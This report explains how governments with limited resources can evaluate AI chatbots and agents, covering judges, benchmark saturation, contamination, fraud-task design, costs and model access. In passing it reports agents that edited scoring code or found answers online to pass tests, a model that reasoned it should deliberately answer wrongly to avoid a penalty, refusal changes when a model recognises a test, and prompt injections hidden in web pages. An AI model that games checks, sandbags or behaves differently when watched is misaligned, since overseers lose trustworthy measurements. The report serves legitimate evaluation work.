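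This result shows how well a scanner can do on a fairly objective question, but it doesn't mean a ministry can skip the check in its own language. According to Vij and colleagues, models often refuse indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite, so a scanner built on English refusals might miss these refusals.

A low score can also come from a broken task. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, one puzzle's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both agents failed another puzzle on all ten attempts, apparently because it required a download and the test environment couldn't reach the site. Cutting off internet access is normally the right precaution, but it can make some puzzles harder or impossible, and the score doesn't show this.

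Transcripts can also suggest the wrong explanation. One agent used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, which suggested that the budget was too small, but doubling it barely helped. Further analysis showed that the agent often got stuck repeating the same reasoning. Transcripts are a good source of hypotheses, but sometimes the only way to test one is to rerun the evaluation.

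High scores need the same scrutiny. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents were marked correct after finding the solutions to hacking puzzles on blogs, looking up a program's future repairs in its version history, or editing the scoring code to report success. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. The education ministry could do similar checks. If the chatbot correctly diagnoses a pupil's mistake before being given the pupil's working, it has probably encountered the question before.

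### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it's being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. To measure how much this could matter, Garg and colleagues gave four open models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, and varied a short note at the start. When the note said the conversation was a formal safety evaluation, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. A note saying the replies would be logged to improve the service raised refusals by only 2.5 points on average.

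The effect also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. In the Indian languages, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. A test that is easily recognised as one may therefore make a chatbot seem both safer and less helpful than pupils would find it.

These figures are for models that were told about the test, which doesn't happen in most real tests. The models were also of moderate size and had their reasoning switched off. So the study shows that models respond to this information, but it doesn't measure how often they recognize a test without being told.

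Some agents do work out that they are being tested. In the third exercise, one created a false identity for a social security application, then remarked that people should use such simulations "responsibly and ethically". In English alone, at least seven transcripts showed this kind of awareness. Unrealistic tools revealed that many of the scenarios were tests. Dubois and colleagues mention another safety benchmark in which error messages displayed a folder called "benchmark".

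Reading transcripts reveals evaluation awareness only when the model expresses it in writing. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would bring a penalty. The transcript would not show the same decision if the model hadn't written it down, and Dubois and colleagues list detecting evaluation awareness as an open problem. A ministry can partly get around this by comparing behaviour. It could ask the same questions once in the tidy style of a benchmark and once as pupils would type them, with spelling mistakes and missing context, and check whether the chatbot is less careful with the pupils' version.

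### What software can check and what needs local knowledge

Much of this work is easy to automate. A program can find missing files, repeated actions and exhausted budgets without a language model. Dubois and colleagues published ready-made scanners for refusals, evaluation awareness and missing commands. Software can also run a judge several times, send borderline replies to a person, repeat a test with a different opening note, and calculate the corrected score and its margin of error.

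*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, found that safety training makes many models less suitable as automated judges of harmful material. If a judge refuses to assess the worst replies and the software leaves those out of the average, as Inspect does with unreadable verdicts, the chatbot will look safer than it is. Testers should read the unscored replies before relying on the average.

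Software can't supply the standard the judge is supposed to meet. In the second exercise, Canada's annotators assessed Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped would have done nothing wrong, but only someone who knew Canadian law would have known that. In the third exercise, annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The answer depends on a country's laws and customs, so a ministry has to settle such questions before anyone labels a reply.

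A judge can also miss differences in tone. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that treated the English "they're still learning" and the Swahili "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as equivalent. A native speaker marked them as different because the Swahili is harsher. The judge and the native speaker agreed on 95% of items overall, but that figure doesn't show problems like a tutoring chatbot telling pupils they are being childish.

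Local checking can be fairly quick. At two minutes each, one person can label 100 replies in under four hours. Writing clear labelling rules and resolving disagreements will probably take longer than the labelling. The ministry would also have to repeat some of this work when it changes the judge, the language or the type of task, since the error rates may change too.

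## Why borrowed tests wear out and what it takes to write new ones

A ministry that has checked its judge carefully can still get a useless score if the test has worn out. As models improve, more of them score near the top of a public test, until their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers call this saturation. The test's questions and answers may also get into the data that companies train new models on, a problem called contamination. Inspect and Moonshot come with many public tests, so their users have to notice when a test stops being informative, and will eventually need tests of their own.

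### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. They studied 60 language-model benchmarks with an index that compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right),$$

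where SE is the standard error of the difference. If the five leading models have nearly the same score, $S$ is close to 1. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

This count depends a lot on how the index adjusts for the number of test items. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, it treats a test with $n$ items as if it had $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best gets 88%. With a standard error based on 20 items, $S$ is 0.84, which is high. With all 400 items, it's 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when they use the full number of items, although the order of the benchmarks changes little. So the claim that nearly half are saturated is shaky, but comparisons between benchmarks are more trustworthy.

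In those comparisons, older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, so a ministry can't assume that a Swahili test will stay useful just because of its language.

Even a test that experts design to be extremely hard may not last long. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular older test. They rejected any question that leading models could answer, and graduate-level reviewers and then experts checked the rest. In early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools (*Introducing Claude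 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The first score was low partly because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer, and tools probably account for some of the later score. But neither seems likely to explain most of such a large rise. At 74%, models may still have room to improve, though how much depends on how many of the official answers are wrong. Scale AI, the data company that organised the exam with the Center for AI Safety, ran a bug bounty in 2025 to find faulty questions.

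Saturation matters less to a buyer than to an institute that tracks the most advanced models. If two tutoring chatbots both get 98% on a good test of fractions, the ministry can buy the cheaper one. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation can mean models have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem if the test was too easy or too narrow, because both chatbots might then fail with real pupils in ways the ministry hasn't measured.

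### Contamination

Contamination is worse for a buyer, because a model trained on a test's answers can score well without having the skill. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, increasingly reflected how much material from the underlying software projects was in a model's training data. A ministry that chose a coding assistant by this score might get one that works much worse on the ministry's own code.

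Test authors can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then filter those files out of their training data, and a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on them. In July 2026, Canada's AI safety institute explained why this isn't enough in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry department (ISED). Developers can use a published test to generate new training data that resembles it. A model might then train on close copies of the questions without seeing the originals or the string.

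The institute therefore recommends keeping part of each test private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. Suppose a chatbot gets 180 of 200 public questions right (90%) and 38 of 50 private ones (76%). The standard error of the 14-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.064,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 27 points, which is some evidence of contamination. With only 25 private questions and the same percentages, the interval would include zero. The comparison also assumes that both parts are equally difficult, so the authors should choose the private questions at random.

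How much to withhold is still an open question. ISED suggests that only withholding a large share will substantially reduce the risk, because developers can easily generate similar data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence. The finding also doesn't conflict much with ISED's advice, because secrecy can keep answers out of training data but can't stop models from getting better at the task.

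The test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, the ministry has to send its questions to the company that runs it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of testing such models protect the evaluator's privacy poorly. The ministry could ask the company to agree in writing not to train on its questions, and it can run open models on its own machines. Otherwise, it should assume that its questions become less private with each use.

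Humanity's Last Exam has private questions too, but Scale AI's leaderboard scores models only on the public ones. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't check how much of a high score is due to contamination.

### What institutes withhold, and what that leaves

A framework like Inspect contains no dangerous knowledge, so an institute can publish it and benefit when users find bugs. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may need detailed questions with correct answers, and anyone who downloads the test gets those answers too.

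The Canadian institute's default is openness, with what it calls "selective disclosure" for three kinds of material:

- datasets with dangerous content, particularly about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- methods of getting round a model's safeguards, which would give attackers a set of instructions
- test items that developers could train on.

For dangerous datasets, it suggests publishing the methods used to build and check the test, a general description of its contents, and possibly some artificial examples. Evaluators could share the data itself with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr similarly argues that the UK and US institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

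A government that installs Inspect or Moonshot can run all the public tests, including some serious ones on cybersecurity. For example, the American centre CAISI has published a version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and the Network used it in its third joint exercise. But installing these tools doesn't give a government the detailed weapons tests or the best current methods of breaking safeguards. ISED mentions government institutions, such as the Network's members, as an example of trusted recipients of such material. A government outside the Network could presumably still ask for it, but would have to show that it can keep the material safe.

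If another institute reports only a score on a withheld test, the government also can't judge the test's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is meant to measure. By reading the tasks and transcripts, researchers found that half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline were faulty. Only the few people with access to a withheld test can check it this way.

Even a government that obtained a dangerous test might measure the wrong model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that safety filters on Claude Fable 5 passed about 8% of the company's tasks to a different model. Most of these were science questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations have to apply for it.

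A ministry that only wants to buy a tutoring chatbot doesn't need weapons tests. It is more likely to need tests of local problems, which it can't borrow because nobody has written them.

### Writing a new test: Kenya's ten fraud tasks

Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks for the Network's joint exercise in July 2025. According to Seah and colleagues, the tasks covered fraud, including phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) and impersonation. Kenya also wrote the simulated tools that an AI agent would need to attempt them. The other tasks, including about 70 more on fraud, came from public benchmarks, so the models might have trained on them. The models are much less likely to have trained on the Kenyan tasks.

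An invented task of the same kind illustrates what such a test requires. A user asks an agent to text 200 people in the name of a mobile-money company, telling them their accounts are frozen and asking for their PINs.

Test writers have to start by defining the risk. Some evaluators use a "risk model", which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Fraudsters can already send 200 identical texts without AI, so an agent that does the same adds little risk. The greater danger may be an agent that writes fluent Swahili, tailors each message to its recipient and answers the replies. If so, the task should give the agent some facts about each recipient and have someone write back.

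The agent also needs tools, in this case a contact list and a function that appears to send texts but only records them. These have to behave like real ones. In the joint exercise, a simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept the site's usual search commands. Agents often used those commands anyway, so the test partly measured whether they could cope with an odd tool. Some tasks hid malicious instructions in web pages or social media profiles, and the agents sometimes copied them as ordinary text. That response looks safe, but more realistic wording might have worked on the same agents.

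Translation multiplies the work. For the joint exercise, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. If a translator changed a customer's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for that reason alone.

Writing a new test also takes people who know the subject. Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions in Humanity's Last Exam and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. A local fraud test should be much cheaper, because its questions don't have to be too hard for the world's best models. Writing one takes someone who investigates fraud at a bank or a mobile-money company, a native speaker, and probably a lawyer.

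A human baseline shows whether a score is good. The Network points out that 10% could be strong or poor depending on how people do. Test writers can get a baseline for ability by giving experts the same tasks. For a test of refusals, they could mix the fraudulent requests with legitimate ones and ask experienced bank staff which they would refuse. If the staff disagree about a request, its wording is probably ambiguous, and the test writers should fix it before testing any model.

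Next, they should try the tasks on a few models and read the transcripts. A task that all the models pass, or all fail, doesn't help compare them, though it may still reveal a common weakness. A pilot can also reveal faults in the scoring. In the joint exercise, the instructions for the LLM judges at first listed only ways to fail, and the judges sometimes reported a failure even when the outcome was acceptable. The organisers rewrote the instructions to define passes as well.

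The scoring rule needs care. In the exercise, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, and failed if it carried out any part of it. An agent that writes the fake text but declines to send it therefore fails, which seems right because the user can send it by hand. Test writers then have to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones. It also helps not to ask the judge anything the test writers already know. Under the main instructions, judges had to work out whether each request was malicious. France's institute tried a version that dropped this question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed.

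Finally, test writers should set aside some tasks at random before publishing the rest. If they have only ten tasks, they can't set aside enough to be useful.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent safely refuses seven of ten fraud tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the agent might refuse most frauds or fewer than half. To get a margin $m$ of five percentage points either way, at a rate $p$ of about 70%, the authors need

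$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 320$$

tasks. If each one takes two hours to write and review, that's about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person, before any translation.

Ten tasks are still a reasonable way to look for a problem. If an agent carries out a phishing campaign even once, that is enough to show it can happen, and no confidence interval is needed. An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tasks. But a test this small is a poor way to show that there isn't a problem, or to compare two agents with similar records.

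Kenya's tasks were also part of a larger set. Pooling tasks this way lets a government with few staff contribute without writing hundreds of them. It gives a more precise estimate of fraud in general, but adds little information about any kind of fraud that only the Kenyan tasks covered.

### What AI coding agents change

AI coding agents can now write most of the code for a test like this, including the simulated tools, the scorer and the translations of both. They are less reliable at deciding what the code should measure.

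In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Zhou, Woo and their colleagues at Amazon had coding assistants write evaluations for 20 AI agents. They counted an evaluation as successful if it ran on the first attempt and produced meaningful results. They didn't count an evaluation as successful if it gave every agent a score of zero, used invented data, or treated the agent's own answers as the correct ones.

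Without specific guidance, the assistants often failed. They typically produced more than 12 measures per agent and favoured things like speed and text length over whether the agent had done its job. Some wrote a sensible plan for judging the meaning of a reply, then wrote code that only counted keywords. A fraud test built this way might look for "I can't help", overlooking an agent that refuses in other words and passing one that says the phrase but sends the texts anyway. The Network warns that human evaluators may also drift towards whatever a machine can easily score.

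Zhou and colleagues then built a system with written instructions on how to design an evaluation, along with templates and reusable code. Its success rate was 65%, against 17.5% for a baseline. When they removed only the instructions and templates, the rate fell to 30%, so this material accounts for much of the gain. It helped most when users gave only a vague request, such as "evaluate this agent". The system is Amazon's own. But three human experts, who didn't know which system had produced each evaluation, also preferred its work in about 80% of comparisons.

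This is encouraging for smaller governments, because the researchers have published the system and anyone can copy its instructions. Newer coding agents would probably do better than older ones even without those instructions. But an evaluation can run and give varied, plausible scores while measuring the wrong thing, and a beginner who makes a vague request is unlikely to notice.

Software can catch some bad tests. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds coding tests from a team's own past work. The agent accepts a test only if a clearly stronger model passes more tasks than a weaker one and the scores leave room to tell models apart. The check needs no human labels, so even a small office could use it for tests of ability.

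An automatic check doesn't work as well for fraud tests. South Korea's institute ran the joint exercise's tasks on larger and smaller versions of the same models. The larger versions were generally safer, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller counterpart. The judge may have made mistakes, or the larger model may have been better at carrying out what the user asked. The check would reject the test in either case, even though in the second the test would have found something important.

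AI can also write the tasks, but variations on the same few tasks add less precision than the same number of independent ones. Suppose Kenya's institute had a model turn its ten tasks into 320 by changing names, companies and amounts. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of 32 similar tasks, the margin of error would be about 20 points, compared with about 5 if all 320 were independent. To narrow it much, the institute would need tasks covering more kinds of fraud. A coding agent could draft these from police reports or customer complaints, and an investigator could discard the unrealistic ones. That's probably much faster than writing each task from scratch.

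People still have to decide which frauds matter most, whether an agent that writes a fake message but doesn't send it has failed, and how many failures are too many. If nobody does, a coding agent will suggest its own answers, because the scorer can't run without rules. An official who can't read the code should at least have the coding agent list these choices in plain language, and go through the list with the fraud investigator before the first run.

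## What the software does not supply: compute, model access, staff and upkeep

To get results from a finished set of fraud tasks, a government needs machines, accounts with model providers, money for both, and people who can keep everything working after the first run. The Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI released on 18 June 2026, is a useful list of these needs because it describes what one well-funded institute had to build around Inspect.

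### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

The UK AI Security Institute spent two years building its testing platform, which it divides into five layers.

| Layer | Purpose | What a government can get |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Run and score tests | Inspect, as working code |
| Isolate | Contain the code that models write and run | Sandboxing tools, as working code |
| Connect | Track and limit staff's use of model providers | Guidance, with code "where it exists" |
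| Run | Give researchers a machine, data and computing power | Guidance, with code "where it exists" |
| Scale | Host the largest open models | Guidance, with code "where it exists" |

The institute's announcement names no software for the last three layers. A government should therefore expect to assemble much of them itself, though it can use ordinary commercial and open-source parts. METR's open-source cloud platform, for example, provides some of the same functions.

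Beginners could easily overlook Connect. If every member of staff has a key to the provider's service, one faulty script can repeat a failed request all weekend and run up a large bill. The usual remedy is for staff to send requests through a gateway, which checks their remaining budget, forwards each request with the office's own key and records how many tokens it used. An auditor can later see which model received which questions.

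UK AISI's toolkit supplies the code for isolating a test, but somebody still has to decide how much isolation the test needs. UK AISI designed the toolkit so that a technical lead and a senior official responsible for the risk could make this decision for each test. A ministry with one programmer may have no senior official in that role.

Running the tools also requires continuing attention. In July 2026, UK AISI described how its engineers had used leading AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform.

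Britain's public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, illustrates the scale that can be involved. It has 5,448 specialised chips in groups of four, and each group shares about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. A single copy of Llama-3.1 405B, at about 810 gigabytes, would nearly fill a group's memory before processing any input. In practice, an engineer would probably compress the model or spread it over several groups. Isambard-AI's tutorial on the latter, *Distributed vLLM Inference*, is for people who already have experience with vLLM, a program for running language models. The centre behind the machine has a team of around 35, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

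The education ministry can test its tutoring chatbot with only Inspect or Moonshot, a laptop, and an account with a spending limit. The other layers matter when a government tests agents that run code or wants to run large models on its own machines.

### What a test costs

The cost of querying a model is the number of tasks, times the number of trials, times the tokens per trial, times the price per token. Take an agent test with 500 tasks, five trials of each and 200,000 tokens per trial. Prices differ a lot between models, and providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, so $5 per million tokens is only an illustrative average. At that price, testing one model costs

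$$500 \times 5 \times 200{,}000 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}500 \text{ dollars}.$$

Each trial costs $1. With ten times the token budget, each trial costs $10 and the whole test costs $25,000. These costs are proportional to the token price, so at $1 per million tokens the whole test would cost $500 with the original budget and $5,000 with the larger one.

Agents use so many tokens because the model typically rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each of $n$ turns adds $k$ tokens, the model processes about

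$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 40 turns of 250 tokens, the finished transcript has only 10,000 tokens, but the model has processed 205,000. Doubling the number of turns to 80 raises this to 810,000, or about four times as many. Many providers give a discount on text that the model has already read, which softens the increase.

The token budget can also change an evaluation's conclusion. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI showed that raising the limits on agents changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of AI progress. A government that can afford only the $2,500 version might conclude that an agent can't commit a certain fraud, even though a criminal with a larger budget could get it to do so. A larger budget doesn't always help, as with the agent that got stuck on Cybench, but a government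 can't know in advance whether it will. It should therefore at least report the limit it used.

Preparation can cost more than the final evaluation. If the evaluators set aside 375 of the 500 tasks for tuning and test ten prompts once on each task, they spend $3,750. The final evaluation, which runs each of the other 125 tasks five times, costs $625.

The easiest way to save money is usually to run fewer trials of each task. Suppose that an agent succeeds on half of all trials, and that the results of two trials of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. Running each of the 500 tasks five times costs $2,500 and gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points for the agent's average success rate. Running each task once costs $500 and raises the standard error to about 2.2 points. But a single trial doesn't show whether the agent is consistent.

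The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs on part of the data, then alternating between small and larger runs until the set-up works. Running ten tasks once each costs $10 and can help a team catch problems, such as the software cutting off the agent's answers, before spending $2,500.

Written tests are far cheaper. If the ministry's 400 questions about pupils' mistakes take 1,000 tokens each, a full run costs $2, and an LLM judge might add about another $2. Staff time is the larger expense. A 10,000-token transcript takes roughly half an hour to read, so reading 50 failed attempts from an agent test takes more than three working days.

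Governments that work in less common languages may pay more for the same test. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of such languages pay more per unit of useful output, and that currency swings make this worse because providers charge in US dollars. If a translated test uses twice as many tokens, the $2,500 run costs $5,000. If the local currency then falls, the budget that the finance ministry approved a year earlier may no longer cover it.

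### What different kinds of model access permit

Most of the tests discussed so far need only query access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and gets replies. Query access lets a ministry compare products, look for harmful answers and measure how often a chatbot makes mistakes. But the provider sees the questions, can change or withdraw the model, and may filter the replies. If the chatbot's score drops between March and June, the ministry may not know whether the model or the filter changed.

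Open weights solve many of these problems. An evaluator who downloads a model's parameters can keep the same version indefinitely, hide the test questions from the developer, and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But the evaluator then has to run the model correctly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about compression and about using the wrong chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's message begins and ends. With the wrong template, the model still replies, but less well, and the software may report no error.

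Hosting a model isn't necessarily cheaper either. If a suitable rented machine costs $20 an hour, leaving it on for a 30-day month costs $14,400, enough for nearly six runs of the $2,500 test. For an office that tests occasionally, the main reasons to host a model are control and privacy. Such an office should switch the machine off between tests.

Some methods, such as probes, require access to a model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. To build a probe, the evaluator records these numbers while the model gives honest and deliberately false answers, then fits a simple classifier that tells the two apart. The classifier can then flag later answers whose internals resemble those of the false ones. It may have learned an irrelevant difference, such as tone, so it needs testing on new cases. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement, lists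 probes among the methods for detecting misalignment that behavioural tests alone would miss. Probes could help when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Anyone can use them on open models, but for a proprietary model the developer has to agree.

Pre-release access gives an evaluator a chance to get flaws fixed before the public uses a model, rather than reporting them afterwards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were gone by the time OpenAI released the model. None of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied documents access to unreleased models or to the internals of proprietary ones.

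Free software doesn't help a government get this access. Developers have much more reason to show an unreleased model to an institute with specialists in biological weapons and secure facilities than to a ministry with one programmer. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but this commitment doesn't entitle any particular government to access.

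Smaller governments may get better access to models as customers. Before signing a contract, the education ministry could ask the tutoring vendor for a test account, notice before the model changes, a few weeks to try each major update, a promise not to train on the test questions and the right to publish results. These terms would let the ministry test the next version of the tutor before pupils use it, though they wouldn't give it access to an unreleased GPT or Claude. The vendor would probably be more willing to agree before the sale than after.

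### Free credits and their terms

Several AI and cloud companies give researchers free credits. Adan and colleagues collected the published terms of the programmes that African projects had used, together with those of some related funders. These are the main ones as of December 2025:

| Provider | Duration and renewal | Terms on publishing results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By project; length undisclosed; renewal at OpenAI's discretion | Undisclosed |
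| Anthropic | By project; researchers must reapply | Undisclosed |
| Google | Credits expire each cycle; competitive reapplication | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Length of the credit agreement; researchers must reapply | Undisclosed |
| AWS | 12 months; competitive reapplication | Undisclosed |
| Oracle | By project; researchers must apply | Undisclosed |
| Lacuna Fund | Grant cycle; competitive | Open data and public results required |
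| Hewlett Foundation | Grant cycle; several years possible | Generally permissive for academic work |

None of these programmes offers long-term access that renews automatically. This is a serious problem for evaluation because scores soon go out of date. A team that tests this year's model on free credits may have to win another competition before it can test next year's. OpenAI and Anthropic also apply their usage policies to credit holders, so anyone testing whether a model will help with fraud should check whether those policies allow the test.

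Adan and colleagues treat credits as giving evaluators only partial control, since the provider can withdraw them, and grants as giving full control for the funded period. They also cite an argument that researchers who depend on a company's resources face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. For example, an official who needs OpenAI to renew credits in June may choose a milder headline in May, even if the company has made no threat.

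In the cost example, a written test costs a few dollars and a modest agent test costs $2,500. A ministry that can pay for such small tests from its own budget should probably do so, because it would give up only a small saving and keep control over when it tests and what it publishes. Paying from its own budget becomes unrealistic if it wants to run the $25,000 version on ten models every year, which would cost $250,000 a year.

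Public compute programmes often serve purposes other than testing AI. According to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), a forum that the governments of Kenya and Italy helped organise announced 1.5 million hours on graphics processors for 130 African innovators, an average of about 11,500 hours each. The recipients are companies and start-ups working on climate resilience, food security and voice AI in local languages. Adan and colleagues point out that Kenya's own AI safety institute has no dedicated compute on the public record. Reserving 1% of a programme this size for public testing would provide 15,000 hours.

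### Staff and budgets

Staff usually cost more than tokens. Two people earning $40,000 a year cost $80,000 together, as much as 32 runs of the $2,500 test. In countries with lower salaries, tokens make up a larger share of the total cost because their prices don't fall with local wages. A single $25,000 run could cost more than a programmer's annual pay.

The UK institute had specialist staff almost from the start. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that three months after the launch, the institute had two dozen researchers with more than 165 years of combined experience, about seven years each. A more recent UK AISI job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, describes several teams that build tools and infrastructure for the researchers. UK AISI says it also employs specialists in cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences, and works with the National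 Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory.

Author lists roughly indicate how many people an institute can put on one project. Adan and colleagues estimate that the paper on the July 2025 joint exercise had 14 authors from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from the UK, 4 from Kenya and 3 from Japan. These counts don't measure total staff, and they don't simply follow national wealth, since Japan had only three authors. But a team of four would lose a quarter of its experience if one person resigned.

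A government can use staff from existing public bodies instead of hiring everyone into a new institute. France's INESIA brings together four such bodies. One of them, the national testing laboratory LNE, has worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, according to LNE (2025). Most of those evaluations probably involved older kinds of AI. Few smaller governments have an equivalent of LNE, but many have a standards laboratory or a statistics office whose staff already understand sampling and measurement error. Teaching them to use Inspect may be easier than teaching statistics to a programmer who already uses it.

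This kind of pooling also makes budgets hard to compare. INESIA can draw on people and equipment that its four members already had, so its own budget would understate what France spends on testing. It is more useful for a smaller government to list the work it needs done each year and estimate the cost.

### Who maintains the tools

The UK institute's engineers still work on Inspect, but other organisations develop many of the add-ons. UK AISI's catalogue, *Inspect Extensions*, lists Meridian Labs as the maintainer of Inspect Scout and the charting tool Inspect Viz, and one person as the developer of a tool that controls which commands a model may run. It lists UK AISI as the developer of the virtual-machine sandbox and a package for cybersecurity tests. A ministry that builds its tests on several add-ons therefore depends on several groups, any of which could lose interest or funding.

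Maintainers also choose the defaults, such as Inspect's rule that the model under test grades itself. An update can change a default, and with it the score. A ministry can guard against this by "pinning" its software, or installing the same recorded version every time. Before upgrading, it can score a set of saved replies with both versions and check any whose scores differ. But it can't stay on an old version forever, because it would miss security fixes and support for new models.

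Maintainers' priorities don't always match those of their users. The UK institute needs to test the most advanced agents, so it makes sense for it to work on sandboxes and cybersecurity. A ministry that wants menus in Swahili or better handling of spelling mistakes can ask for them, but the institute doesn't have to provide them. The organisations that UK AISI lists as having received its help with the sandboxing tools all had engineers already.

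The AI Verify Foundation updated Moonshot's code on 3 February 2026, when a public index last checked the project. The tool was at version 0.7.6, and the Foundation still described it as a beta, so users should expect it to change. It had only two open issues (public reports of faults or requests for features), which could mean that the Foundation fixes problems quickly or that few people report them. It also had 59 forks, or public copies, but people often make a copy just to look around, so the count is a poor measure of how many organisations could take over the work.

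If the funding for either tool ended, existing copies would keep working for a while. Then a provider would change how its service accepts requests, or a new model would need a setting that the old code doesn't have. Moonshot requires Python 3.11, which will eventually stop getting security fixes, so somebody would have to adapt the tool to a newer version. A ministry might not notice a problem until it tried to test a new model and couldn't.

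### What the right to change the code is worth

The licences of both tools let anyone copy and change the code, but some changes are much harder than others. An official can add questions to a spreadsheet, but writing a new scorer takes a programmer. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* explains that to add a new kind of sandbox, a programmer has to write a class with methods for running commands, handling files, and starting and closing the environment. A small mistake in that code could give the model being tested access to the ministry's network.

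Maintaining a separate copy of the whole tool is even harder. Each time the original developers fix a fault, the ministry has to merge the fix with its own changes and check that both still work. It's usually better to put changes in a separate add-on, so that the ministry can still update the main tool normally. The ministry could also offer its improvements to the original project. If the project's maintainers accepted the code, they would then look after it.

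AI coding agents make much of this work cheaper. An agent could probably update a connector after a provider changed its service, and the ministry could check the repair by rerunning a few old tests. The ministry would still need staff who can tell whether a change to the scorer has altered what counts as a correct answer, and who can test a sandbox by trying to break out of it.

A government benefits from the right to change the software's code even if it never does. The UK institute can stop updating Inspect, but it can't take back the copies that people already have. OpenAI, by contrast, can decline to renew a project's credits. A smaller government is therefore less likely to lose the software than any other part of its testing arrangements, and free model access is one of the parts it is most likely to lose. Governments can also use the right to change the code more easily together.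 Five governments that rely on Moonshot could share the salary of one engineer to maintain it, which would be hard for any of them to justify alone.

### The French advice for evaluators with few resources

The French institute INESIA addressed these limits in *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which the UK AI Security Institute summarised in July 2026. INESIA considers shortages of time, compute, access and expertise. It recommends working backwards from the decision, starting with a lightweight test, and stating the limitations in any report of the results.

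Working backwards from the decision can show that a test is unnecessary. If only one vendor offers a tutor in the ministry's language and the minister will buy it whatever the score, comparing it with rivals would waste money. A test could still inform other decisions, such as whether pupils under ten should use the tutor without a teacher present.

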